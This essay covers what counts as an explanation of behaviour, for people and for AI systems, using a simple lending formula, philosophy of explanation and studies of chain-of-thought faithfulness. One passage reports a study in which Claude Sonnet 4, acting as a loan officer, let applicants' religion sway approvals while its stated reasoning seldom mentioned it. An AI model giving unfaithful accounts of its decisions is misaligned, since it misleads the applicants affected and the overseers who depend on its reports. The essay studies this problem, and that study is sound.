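# What counts as an explanation of behaviour, for humans and for AI systems

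## What does it mean to explain what a person or a machine did?

To explain behaviour is to say why a person or a machine did a particular thing. People often ask one another for such explanations and usually accept reasons as answers, such as "she took the bus because it was raining". Philosophers have long argued about what makes a good answer, and psychologists have tested how often people explain their own behaviour correctly. Computer scientists took up the subject when programs that learn from data began to sort job applications, loan requests and medical scans. Even the engineers who build such a program often cannot tell why it produced a given output. The attempt to find out is called explainable AI.

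Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan. A loan officer reads the file and refuses. The bank also runs the file through a computer model, and the output is also a refusal. The applicant asks why.

One answer cites a regularity, such as that this bank turns down nearly everyone with three missed payments on record. Another names a cause, something that made a difference to the outcome, such as the third missed payment, without which the loan would have gone through. The officer might instead give her reason, the consideration she based her decision on, for instance that people who have missed three payments tend to miss more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) treats as basic the distinction between a consideration that moved someone to act and a good reason for acting. Someone who knew enough about brains or computers could also describe the internal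 mechanism, the steps that led from the file to the refusal.

In everyday cases the four answers tend to agree, so people don't bother to separate them, but sometimes they differ. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, analysed 26,501 decisions that credit officers at a large bank made in March 2016. The requests came from companies that already owed the bank money and wanted easier terms, and the officers had to weigh much the same things as they would for a new loan. After adjusting for loan size, credit rating, the individual officer and other recorded factors, Baer and Schnall found that officers approved fewer requests between 11:00 and 14:00 than earlier in the morning. A typical request had about a 36% chance of approval before 11:00 and about a 32% chance between 13:00 and 14:00. Approvals recovered in mid-afternoon and fell again after 17:00.

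That is a regularity, and it may well point to a cause, since tired people tend to fall back on the default option, which here was refusal. The bank's log recorded only the time of each decision, so the tiredness is inferred from the pattern. But the time of day is not any officer's reason for refusing, and no officer records it as one in the file.

### A lending rule small enough to see through

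The computer model is easier to study if it is very simple. Let it compute

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

with income in tens of thousands of pounds, and let it refuse whenever the score falls below zero. Real lending is closer to this than one might think. According to *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021), consumer lenders in practice use scorecards that people can read and that regulators have approved. The applicant has an income of 4 and three missed payments, which gives 8 − 9 = −1 and a refusal. With two missed payments the score would be 8 − 6 = 2, and the model would approve.

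The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the account of explanation from which most later discussion starts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* presents it, an explanation is a valid argument with true premises, and its conclusion is the event to be explained. The premises must include at least one law of nature that the argument needs in order to be valid. For example, a sample of gas expanded because someone heated it at constant pressure, and all gases expand when heated at constant pressure. An accidental truth cannot replace the law. Even if every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 was bald, being on the board does not explain why any of them was bald. For Hempel, understanding an event means seeing from the law and the circumstances that it was to be expected.

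The model's refusal follows from the bank's rule and the applicant's two figures. This explanation has the form Hempel wanted, although the rule is not a law of nature.

Some arguments have that shape but are not explanations. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the laws of optics, and this explains the shadow's length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the same laws, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The lending rule has the same problem. We can deduce from a score of −1 and an income of 4 that the applicant missed three payments, but the score does not explain why the applicant missed them. Another example is a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so we can deduce that he won't, but the pills are not the reason. An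 obvious diagnosis is that these arguments leave out what caused what.

Michael Scriven argued, against Carl Hempel, that an explanation need not mention a law. For example, "my knee hit the desk" explains why the inkwell tipped over. Hempel replied that anyone who gives this explanation tacitly claims that some law links knocks to spills. If he is right, a loan officer who tells an applicant "you missed three payments" relies on a general rule, even if she couldn't state it.

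### Changing one thing at a time

James Woodward's account of causal explanation replaces the demand for a law with a test of whether the outcome would change if someone changed one factor alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) states the condition more exactly: *C* causes *E* if some possible intervention on *C* would change *E*, or the probability of *E*, only through *C*. Removing one missed payment would turn the refusal into an approval. So would raising the income from 4 to 4.5, since that brings the score to exactly zero, which is enough. The colour of the applicant's shoes fails the test because changing it would not change the outcome, and the man's birth control pills fail for the same reason.

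On this view, a good explanation lets us answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. With the lending formula, we can work out the decision for every combination of income and missed payments, whereas "you missed one payment too many" lets us answer only one or two such questions. Explanations also differ in the conditions under which they hold. Hooke's law, which relates the force in a spring to its extension, holds until someone overstretches the spring, while the lending rule holds for any figures we enter until the bank replaces it.

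Machines are easier to test in this way. We can find out what the model would have done with a different file by changing the file and running the model again. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) makes this point about computer systems in general. The officer cannot forget the file and judge it again, so Baer and Schnall had to compare thousands of different requests and correct statistically for the differences between them.

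An outcome usually has many causes, and which of them is worth mentioning depends on what the questioner had in mind. Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. The drought explains why famine struck this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Many why-questions are therefore contrastive, meaning that the questioner wants to know why one thing happened rather than another. To answer them, Lipton proposes looking for a cause in the actual case that has no counterpart in the contrasting case.

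The lending rule shows how much turns on the comparison.

| Person | Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 4 | 3 | −1 | Refusal |
| Neighbour | 4 | 0 | 8 | Approval |
| Sister | 6 | 3 | 3 | Approval |
| Colleague | 5 | 1 | 7 | Approval |

The missed payments explain why the model refused the applicant rather than the neighbour, whose income is the same. Income explains why it refused the applicant rather than the sister, who has missed just as many payments. The colleague is a harder case because both income and payment record differ, and either difference would have been enough. The applicant would have got the loan with the colleague's income alone (10 − 9 = 1) or with the colleague's payment record alone (8 − 3 = 5). Lipton lists the problem of several differences among the questions that a fuller account would have to settle.

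Lipton also remarks that the neighbour is only a stand-in. We would rather compare the applicant with the same applicant in slightly different circumstances, which nobody can do in ordinary life but anybody can do with a lending model.

Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) adopts Lipton's point that answering one requires knowing only the difference between two cases, not the remaining causes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) applies this in a form a bank could send to a loan applicant: your income was £30,000, and with £45,000 you would have got the loan. The letter describes a counterfactual, a case like the actual one except for a specified change, and conveys nothing about how the system works inside.

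### What the formula leaves out

The formula explains the score as completely as anything could. It doesn't explain why a missed payment counts for 3 and ten thousand pounds of income for 2. Perhaps a manager chose those weights, or perhaps a program fitted them to the records of earlier borrowers. It also doesn't explain why the cut-off is zero, or why the applicant missed the payments. The philosopher Michael Strevens uses the term *framework* for the things an explanation takes for granted to get the rest right. Relying on a framework works well until someone asks about it, as an applicant who missed three payments while in hospital probably would.

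The formula may also fail to describe the mechanism. One program could multiply and subtract, while another could look up each decision in a table that lists every combination of figures. Both would make the same decision about each applicant, so changing the inputs and watching the decisions would not tell them apart. Likewise, a medical trial can establish that a drug cures people without revealing how. Philosophers disagree about how much of the mechanism an explanation needs. Carl Craver holds that more relevant detail makes an explanation better, while critics reply that leaving detail out can improve it. The right amount seems to depend on who is asking. The voltages in the bank's server are of no use to the applicant, but a technician looking for a fault might want them. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) surveys the philosophical theories and reaches roughly the same conclusion,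 that different types of explanation suit different goals.

Explaining a refusal is different from justifying it. "Explain your decision" ordinarily often means "defend it", but theories like Hempel's deliberately set that use aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Galahad, who sticks pins in a flag because of false beliefs and crazy desires. His reasons explain what he is doing but do not justify it at all. Three missed payments might also fully justify a refusal without explaining it, if the officer in fact refused because she disliked the applicant's accent.

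Predicting behaviour is also different from explaining it. Someone who has noticed that the bank refuses most people from a certain street can predict the next refusal fairly well. But the street doesn't explain the refusal, because the bank's formula doesn't use it and moving house wouldn't change the applicant's score. A factor can also help explain an outcome without making it likely. Hempel required a statistical explanation to make its outcome highly probable. Wesley Salmon dropped that requirement. On his account, a treatment that cures only one patient in five can still be part of why a particular patient recovered. Similarly, the time of day in Baer and Schnall's bank shifts the probability of approval by about four percentage points, which is too little to help much in predicting the decision on any single file.

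### Explanations that sound right

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is far more complex than the one-line lending rule. It splits the text it receives into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each into a list of numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic then transform these numbers using weights like the 2 and the 3 in the lending rule, but a model often has billions of weights, and training sets them all. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. It uses the final activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model writes everything this way, including its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before their answer. The chain of thought can affect the answer because each new token depends on the text so far, but it is generated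 text, not a readout of the activations.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask a language model "why did you say that?" usually want considerations that, if true, would make sense of the answer, rather than the chain of activations. It also argues that language models can supply such considerations. This seems right as a description of what people often want. But a refused applicant may want to know what actually produced the refusal, and a consideration can make sense of a decision without having played any part in it.

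AI researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the behaviour, and *plausible* if it sounds right to its audience, whether or not it is faithful. If the bank told the applicant "you have not been in your job long enough", that would be plausible but unfaithful, because the formula does not include time in a job. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing the two, which they thought was dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful account of how the program reached it. They also argued that asking people to rate an explanation cannot establish that it is faithful, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and everyone else can judge only whether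 it convinces them.

An explanation can also be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions as a result, although none of the highlights show what the model relied on. Later work accordingly treats usefulness as a separate quality. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists utility alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

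*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the loan example. Language models acted as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications, and the researchers varied one feature at a time, which applies Woodward's test to a machine. When only a sentence about the applicant's religion changed, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the chain of thought cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would satisfy a reader who saw only that one. The effect is an average, and some of the individual flips may be chance variation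 between runs, but the stated reasons clearly omit something that affected the decisions.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies what happened, so Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking whether it is faithful enough for the purpose and for which cases. The same question applies when outsiders explain a network, whether they fit a simple model that imitates it (a surrogate model) or trace the steps inside it that cause its output. Tracing those steps is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, and others use the term.

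With people, we seem to have a shortcut, because we can ask them. Most philosophers think that a person has *privileged access* to her own mind, a way of knowing her own states that an equally informed observer lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes the claim that such knowledge is especially secure from the claim that people reach it, at least sometimes, by a method only they can use, such as introspection. Neither claim makes anyone infallible. In the encyclopedia's example, Kate believes her therapist when he mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother. A minority of philosophers doubt that self-knowledge is special at all. Gilbert Ryle thought that people know themselves somewhat better than others know them mainly because they are always present to observe themselves.

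Anyone who has the lending rule's formula and the applicant's file knows all there is to know about the score. The loan officer, however, seems to know something about her decision that an onlooker doesn't. She can report that she was thinking about the missed payments when she refused the loan, and she is probably right. But whether she would have refused the same application at nine in the morning is a question about causes, and having made the decision does not obviously help her answer it.

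## Is it an explanation if only the one who gives it understands it?

A loan officer who refuses an application because of three missed payments can tell the applicant so in one sentence. What happens inside a large neural network is harder to put into words. Suppose the bank has replaced its simple lending rule with such a network, and an engineer spends a month tracing a single refusal through it. She fills a notebook with symbols she invented. Every line is correct, and she can use the notebook to work out what the network would have done with other applications. When the applicant asks why the bank refused the loan, the engineer hands over a copy of the notebook, but nobody except her can understand it.

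Whether the applicant now has an explanation depends partly on what "explanation" means. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, imagines a neuroscience professor, Jon, who explains the action potential to his class. The action potential is the electrical pulse that nerve cells use to signal, and we also say that sodium and potassium ions crossing the cell's membrane explain it. But it would be odd to say that Jon and the ions explain it, because Jon tells people about the pulse while the ions produce it.

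Craver treats what the ions do as basic. An explanation in this sense is the set of facts responsible for an event, and nobody has to know them. Wesley Salmon defended the same view, the ontic conception of explanation. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, he mentions the people who fell ill after an American Legion convention in Philadelphia in 1976. Nobody could give a satisfactory explanation until investigators identified the Legionella bacterium. On the ontic conception, the bacterium already explained the illness before they identified it.

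On this view, the facts inside the network explain the refusal, and the notebook describes them correctly even though it baffles the applicant. Similarly, Jon could give a flawless lecture on the action potential that leaves his students lost, or a false one, about black holes inside the cell, that they understand perfectly and repeat in the exam. Their understanding has no bearing on whether the lecture is correct. Craver calls questions about how to organise a lecture or draw a diagram interesting but "downstream" from the question of what explains what.

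*Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018) objects to this use of the word, because explanations can be good or bad and physical things do not aim at any standard of goodness. This seems a fair point about language. But Craver could give up the word and still hold that Jon's black-hole lecture fails because of what happens in cells, however well the class understood it.

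Carl Hempel accepted that people often use "explain" to mean making something plain to somebody. He regarded that as a pragmatic matter, which depends on who is speaking to whom, and kept it separate from his own question. As Salmon notes, he knew that people who answer a why-question usually leave out what the questioner already knows. But he wanted a concept of scientific explanation that didn't depend on the audience, just as a mathematical proof is still a proof when a reader can't follow it. So if the notebook meets his conditions, it explains the refusal regardless of who can read it.

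### Explaining something to someone

Peter Achinstein started from the act of explaining. On his view, as Salmon reports it, someone who explains an event must intend her words to make it understandable and believe they answer the question correctly. The words alone don't determine whether she is explaining. A doctor who says "He drank too much last night" may be explaining why John feels ill, while John's wife may use the same sentence to criticise him.

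Achinstein also separated correct explanations from good ones. A correct explanation can be a bad one if it doesn't suit what the listeners know or care about. A good one gives them a kind of understanding they lack, want and would benefit from, or at least the explainer has reason to believe it will. Every line in the engineer's notebook is true, so if she hands it over hoping the applicant will understand it, she has given a correct but poor explanation. If she knows the applicant can't follow it and hands it over only to end the conversation, she hasn't explained anything.

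Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and held that the context fixes which question someone is asking. He represented a question by three items:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the fact in question, X is the set of alternatives the questioner contrasts it with, as in Lipton's famine example, and R is the relation a relevant answer must have to P and X. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam, rather than Eve, ate it, or why he ate an apple rather than a pear.

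A true account can therefore be useless because it answers the wrong question. The applicant probably wants to know which items in the file led to a refusal rather than an approval. If the notebook only records why one activation came out at 0.62 rather than 0.58, it answers the engineer's question instead. But for van Fraassen an answer is a proposition, and many different sentences can express the same proposition. So if the notebook does contain the answer to the applicant's question, it contains that answer even if its notation is unreadable.

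In 1985, Salmon and Philip Kitcher noticed that van Fraassen's account puts no limit on the relevance relation R, an objection they later published. If someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and takes "astral influence" as the relevance relation, a true description of the planets at Kennedy's birth, together with a suitable astrological theory, gets the highest rating as an explanation. Salmon made a similar complaint about Achinstein. According to Achinstein, we understand why Nero fiddled if we know that "the reason Nero fiddled is that he was happy" is correct, but Achinstein didn't say how the happiness must be connected to the fiddling for that statement to be correct. Both accounts seem to need an independent test of what made a difference, such as Woodward's.

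None of these philosophers makes the questioner's understanding a condition for something to be an explanation. Even Achinstein requires only that the explainer aim at it. So the notebook can count as an explanation on any of the four views and still be useless to the person who asked. Hempel's comparison with proofs also shows a practical difficulty. A proof that only its author can follow may be valid, but other mathematicians can't tell until somebody, or a proof-checking program, has gone through it. To anyone but the engineer, the notebook looks just like forty pages of nonsense. She says it is perfectly clear to her, so it matters whether that is evidence of anything.

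### How clear it seems to the explainer

In a study described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding of everyday devices. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. They also tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

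Participants rated their own understanding lower after writing explanations than before, a result that Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge less for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully explain the result. Other researchers have found the illusion in experts and in children. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

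*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a milder interpretation, that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact. "How does this work?" can ask for either. Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know how to connect them, not how radio waves work. Rozenblit and Keil's training on the scale should have reduced this confusion, though it may not have eliminated it. Either way, people's feeling that they understood a mechanism was a poor guide to whether they could explain it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists suffer from the illusion too.

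The engineer is better off than Rozenblit and Keil's participants were at the start, because she has already written her explanation down. She can also say what the network would do with other files. Craver similarly holds that Jon understands the action potential if he can, for example, answer questions about how it would change with different ion concentrations. The engineer's answers to such questions about the network are much better evidence that she understands it than her sense that the notebook is clear.

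She could still be badly wrong about how clear it is to others. Elizabeth Newton studied this kind of mistake for her doctorate in psychology at Stanford in 1990. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, she gave some participants, the tappers, a list of 25 well-known songs such as "Happy Birthday to You". Each tapper chose a song and tapped its rhythm for a listener, who tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time, according to Defense Industry Daily. Listeners named 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5%.

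The low score isn't surprising in itself, since a rhythm without a melody gives listeners very little information. But the tappers expected a success rate twenty times higher. They could hear the song in their heads while they knocked, and the listeners could not. Unlike people who overrate how well they understand a zip, the tappers were right about what they knew, but they overestimated how much of it they were conveying.

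### A program that recited its rules

Programmers met the same problem in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning it drew conclusions from rules that people had written after consulting specialists. When it asked a question about the patient, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering, and MYCIN would print the rule that had led it to ask.

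*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces part of a consultation between a doctor and the program MYCIN. MYCIN prompted the doctor to say whether the patient was a "compromised host", a person with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY, and the program printed a rule that linked this to whether the patient was immunosuppressed. A second WHY brought up a rule about whether the patient had received corticosteroids. A third brought up a rule that, for a patient with bacterial meningitis, counted steroids as evidence for *E. coli* (strength 0.4) and for another bacterium (strength 0.2).

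These explanations were faithful, since the program did run on the rules it printed. Clancey discovered how little they explained when he was building GUIDON, a program meant to turn MYCIN's rules into lessons for medical students. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled puzzling over it soon after joining the project, because he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct. The reason is that tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN had no record of this and could give the right advice without it.

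Clancey found that the rules lacked not only justifications but also the relations between their concepts and the strategy behind a diagnosis. The program's knowledge base didn't include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The order in which MYCIN considered possibilities depended partly on how an author had ordered the clauses of a rule and partly on the order in which people had entered the rules. A student can't learn from the rule numbers why a doctor should consider bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis.

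When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they normally went through. Clancey suggests that experience had taught them to skip steps that rarely change from one patient to the next.

Printing every step would not have helped much, because a full account of the tetracycline rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something they already know. Most readers are content to learn that the drug discolours teeth, and nobody asks why that is undesirable. But the connection can be false. Medical students learned to think of bacteria as "eating glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis.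 Research has discredited that account of the mechanism, but it still helps people remember the sign.

Ten years later Clancey concluded that no system is a "glass box" in itself. Whether people can see how it works depends on how its design relates to the practices of the community that uses it.

In *Explainable AI*, Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg argued that the researchers who revived the subject in the 2010s risked a similar failure, because most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. As a rough check, they went through a reading list that researchers in the field had put together for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on the topic, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research. In 14 of the 17, the researchers presented something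 they could have tested on people, but in 10 of those they did not test it.

Miller and his colleagues called the survey illustrative, and it is small. It also provides little evidence about work since 2017, but the problem persists. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports a large-scale experiment on how developers struggle to design explanations that are meaningful to end users.

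Testing explanations on people has its own danger. According to Miller and his colleagues' summary of the psychology, people judge an explanation more by whether it is useful and relevant than by how likely the cited cause is to be true. They also prefer simple explanations to more probable ones more strongly than they should. That strengthens Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by people's ratings.

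### Reasoning text and its readers

Chains of thought seem easier to understand than explanations in special notation, because language models write them in ordinary sentences. But people who read a chain of thought may still be unable to tell which sentences led to which, whether or not it is faithful.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this with two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, and 15 school arithmetic problems. They chose a target sentence in a model's reasoning, deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the target sentence again. If the new sentence had a different meaning, they counted the deleted one as an influence. They then showed people the original text with four earlier sentences marked and asked which one had influenced the target sentence. Only one of the four had. As a hint,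 participants also saw how the target sentence would have changed.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the length of the sprints, is an obvious choice.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 such questions. They got 29% right on average, where guessing would give 25%, and the best got 48%. Neither a scientific education nor spending longer on a question made a detectable difference. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and a worse-than-guessing 21% on Qwen-3's.

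This shows that people can't predict what deleting a sentence will do, at least with easy arithmetic and these two models. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand the reasoning. The problem itself gives the length of James's sprints, so the model still has that information after the researchers delete the sentence that repeats it. That sentence then counts as having no influence, even if the model would have used it had it stayed. The lending example had the same difficulty, because either of two differences between the applicant and the colleague was enough to change the decision.

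Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, used other language models as the readers. They took a good explanation to be one that leads a new user to the conclusion the explainer intended. They had a separate model remove any outright statement of the answer from one model's reasoning text, then gave the text to other models in place of their own reasoning. They also tried texts assembled sentence by sentence from several models' suggestions. On medical calculations, sharing a text raised agreement among five models from 25% to 66%. When the task was to work out the instruction behind a few examples, the assembled texts raised agreement from 54% to 62%.

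The models also made mistakes by following each other's reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got 43% of the medical calculations right with its own reasoning and 24% with reasoning from a much smaller model. The smaller model improved from 14% to 26% when it received GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. A text can evidently make its readers agree more often without making them more accurate. When Pal and colleagues gave another small model further training on these calculations, agreement among the models that read its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

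The two experiments measured different things, so they don't show that models can follow reasoning text that people can't. A reader can reach the intended answer without knowing which sentences influenced which. Models may also agree because they have similar tendencies, as Pal and colleagues acknowledge, and three of their five models have "Qwen" in their names. Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare rated some of the texts, and the ones that produced more agreement among models got better ratings, but there were only four sources of text to compare. The participants also rated how clear the reasoning was and how confident they were that they had understood it, and Rozenblit and Keil's results are a reason not to rely on such ratings.

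An account of behaviour can be true, understood by whoever gives it, or understood by the person who asked for it, and any one of these can hold without the others. The engineer's notebook is true and she understands it, but the applicant doesn't. The tetracycline rule was sound even when the physicians who followed it couldn't say why. The story about bacteria eating glucose is false, but both teachers and students can understand it.

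Each achievement also needs its own test. The engineer can test whether the notebook is true by changing the file, running the network again and comparing the result with what the notebook implies. A colleague can test her understanding by asking her to predict the result before she runs the network. The applicant's understanding has to be tested on the applicant, for example by asking whether the bank would have approved the loan with one fewer missed payment.

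## What makes a reason the reason for which someone acted?

In the earlier example, a loan officer refuses an applicant because of his accent, although his three missed payments would justify the refusal. We can add that she knows about the payments, and that the accent matters to her because she thinks people from his part of the country are bad with money. When he asks for an explanation, she mentions the missed payments.

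What she tells him is true and he understands it, but it isn't the reason for which she refused.

Philosophers describe cases like this with three terms. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. The missed payments are a normative reason to refuse the loan. A *motivating reason* is a consideration the agent acted on, here that the applicant comes from a certain region. An *explanatory reason* is anything that explains why the action happened, including causes the agent did not consider. The officer's prejudice is an explanatory reason because it explains why she counted the region against him. It is not a motivating reason, because she did not treat her own prejudice as grounds for refusing.

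A normative reason can favour an action without settling whether one should do it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to.

The three terms stand for roles, and one fact can play all of them. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, gives the example of a drop in temperature. It is a reason for her to bring her tulips indoors, the reason for which her neighbour Mrs B brought hers in, and the explanation of why the tulips Alvarez left outside died. Alvarez argues that many philosophers are wrong to treat motivating and explanatory reasons as the same thing. For example, Fred's generosity explains why he gives a lot to charity, but it is not what he sees in favour of giving. Similarly, Angie missed a party because she forgot about it, but she did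 not forget it in the light of any consideration.

The loan officer had two considerations in mind when she refused. Philosophers of action have tried to explain what connects one of these considerations, but not the other, to her refusal.

### Anscombe's question

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004) distinguishes three senses of the question in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*. If someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries, "Why?" can ask for her evidence, such as a sign she read. If the lights have gone out, "Why?" asks for a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man suddenly walks out of a lecture, "Why?" asks for his reason, perhaps that he needed more coffee.

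Anscombe wanted to define the question about the man and his coffee. She couldn't define it as the question that asks for someone's reason for acting, because she wanted to explain what a reason for acting is. So she looked at the answers people give, starting with those that reject the question.

A person can reject the question "Why are you doing that?" by answering "I did not know I was doing that." In an example from God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. If we ask why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can reject the question this way, even though sawing Smith's plank and sawing the plank in front of him are the same action.

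The question also fails to apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk of a muscle as someone falls asleep. Anscombe again had to avoid circularity, since "involuntary" is close in meaning to "not intentional". She relied on the idea that people know some things about themselves without observation. For example, we usually know where our limbs are without looking or relying on a sensation such as a tingle in the knee. Someone whose leg jerks as he falls asleep knows in this way that it jerked, but he doesn't know in this way what made it jerk. By contrast, someone who gets up to open the door because she heard a knock had to hear the knock to know about it, but she doesn't need to observe anything more to know that it is why she got up.

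Someone who answers "For no particular reason" or "I don't know why I did it" is not rejecting the question "Why did you do it?" A person who is doodling can give the first answer, just as someone with no money in her pocket can answer "none" when asked how much she has. But Anscombe thought that if nobody ever gave any other answer, neither the question nor intentional action would exist.

Her best-known example is a man who is pumping poisoned water into the tank that supplies a house. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, the man is asked why he is moving his arm up and down, and he answers that he is pumping water. Asked why he is pumping, he says he is replenishing the house's water supply. If he is a murderer, he could add that he is doing this to poison the people who live there. These are four descriptions of one action, and each after the first gives the intention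 with which he does what the previous one describes. If the pump squeaks and he hasn't noticed, he is also making a noise, but not intentionally. Actions are intentional only under some descriptions. For example, when Oedipus intentionally struck a man on the road, he unintentionally struck his father with the same blow.

Now suppose the man knows about the poison but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." Anscombe held that this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional. If it is true, he is pumping intentionally but not poisoning anyone intentionally, though he may well be to blame for their deaths. She saw that this seems to let people choose their intentions by announcing them, and asked whether a man's word can settle the matter. His word is surely not our only evidence. If he came back later to check that everyone had drunk the water,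 we would have good grounds for disbelieving him.

Anscombe denied that a motive is a cause. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" is giving a cause, which they know without observation. "I killed him because he killed my brother" also refers to something in the past, but the brother's death makes sense as a motive only through the ideas of good and harm. Anscombe admitted that the line between motives and causes is not always sharp, as with "I put it down because he told me to".

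Anscombe's question applies to the loan officer, who knew that she was refusing the loan. But the officer can answer it by citing the missed payments, which is the sort of answer Anscombe's account leads us to expect, and she may even believe it. Speaks points out that people who deceive themselves about why they did something have still acted intentionally, and he sees no way for Anscombe's account, as he reconstructs it, to avoid this difficulty. So the account can identify the refusal as intentional, but we need something more to determine whether the officer's reason was the accent or the missed payments.

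### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

In the early 1960s many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied even that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" cites the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Donald Davidson did more than anyone to change this view, with a 1963 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001).

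Davidson holds that to know someone's reason for an action, we have to know what about it appealed to her, not just that it did. So a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and believes that her action is of that kind. Davidson calls this attitude and belief together her *primary reason*. We rarely state both. A sailor who says that easing one sail will stop another from backing doesn't need to add that she wants to stop it. The attitude can be anything from a lifelong principle to a sudden whim. Davidson allows that a man might have a yen all his life to drink a can of paint, and finally give in to it, without ever believing that it was worth doing.

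Like Anscombe, Davidson thinks that a reason explains an action only under a description. In his example, he comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and also alerts a prowler. He has performed one action, but his wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler.

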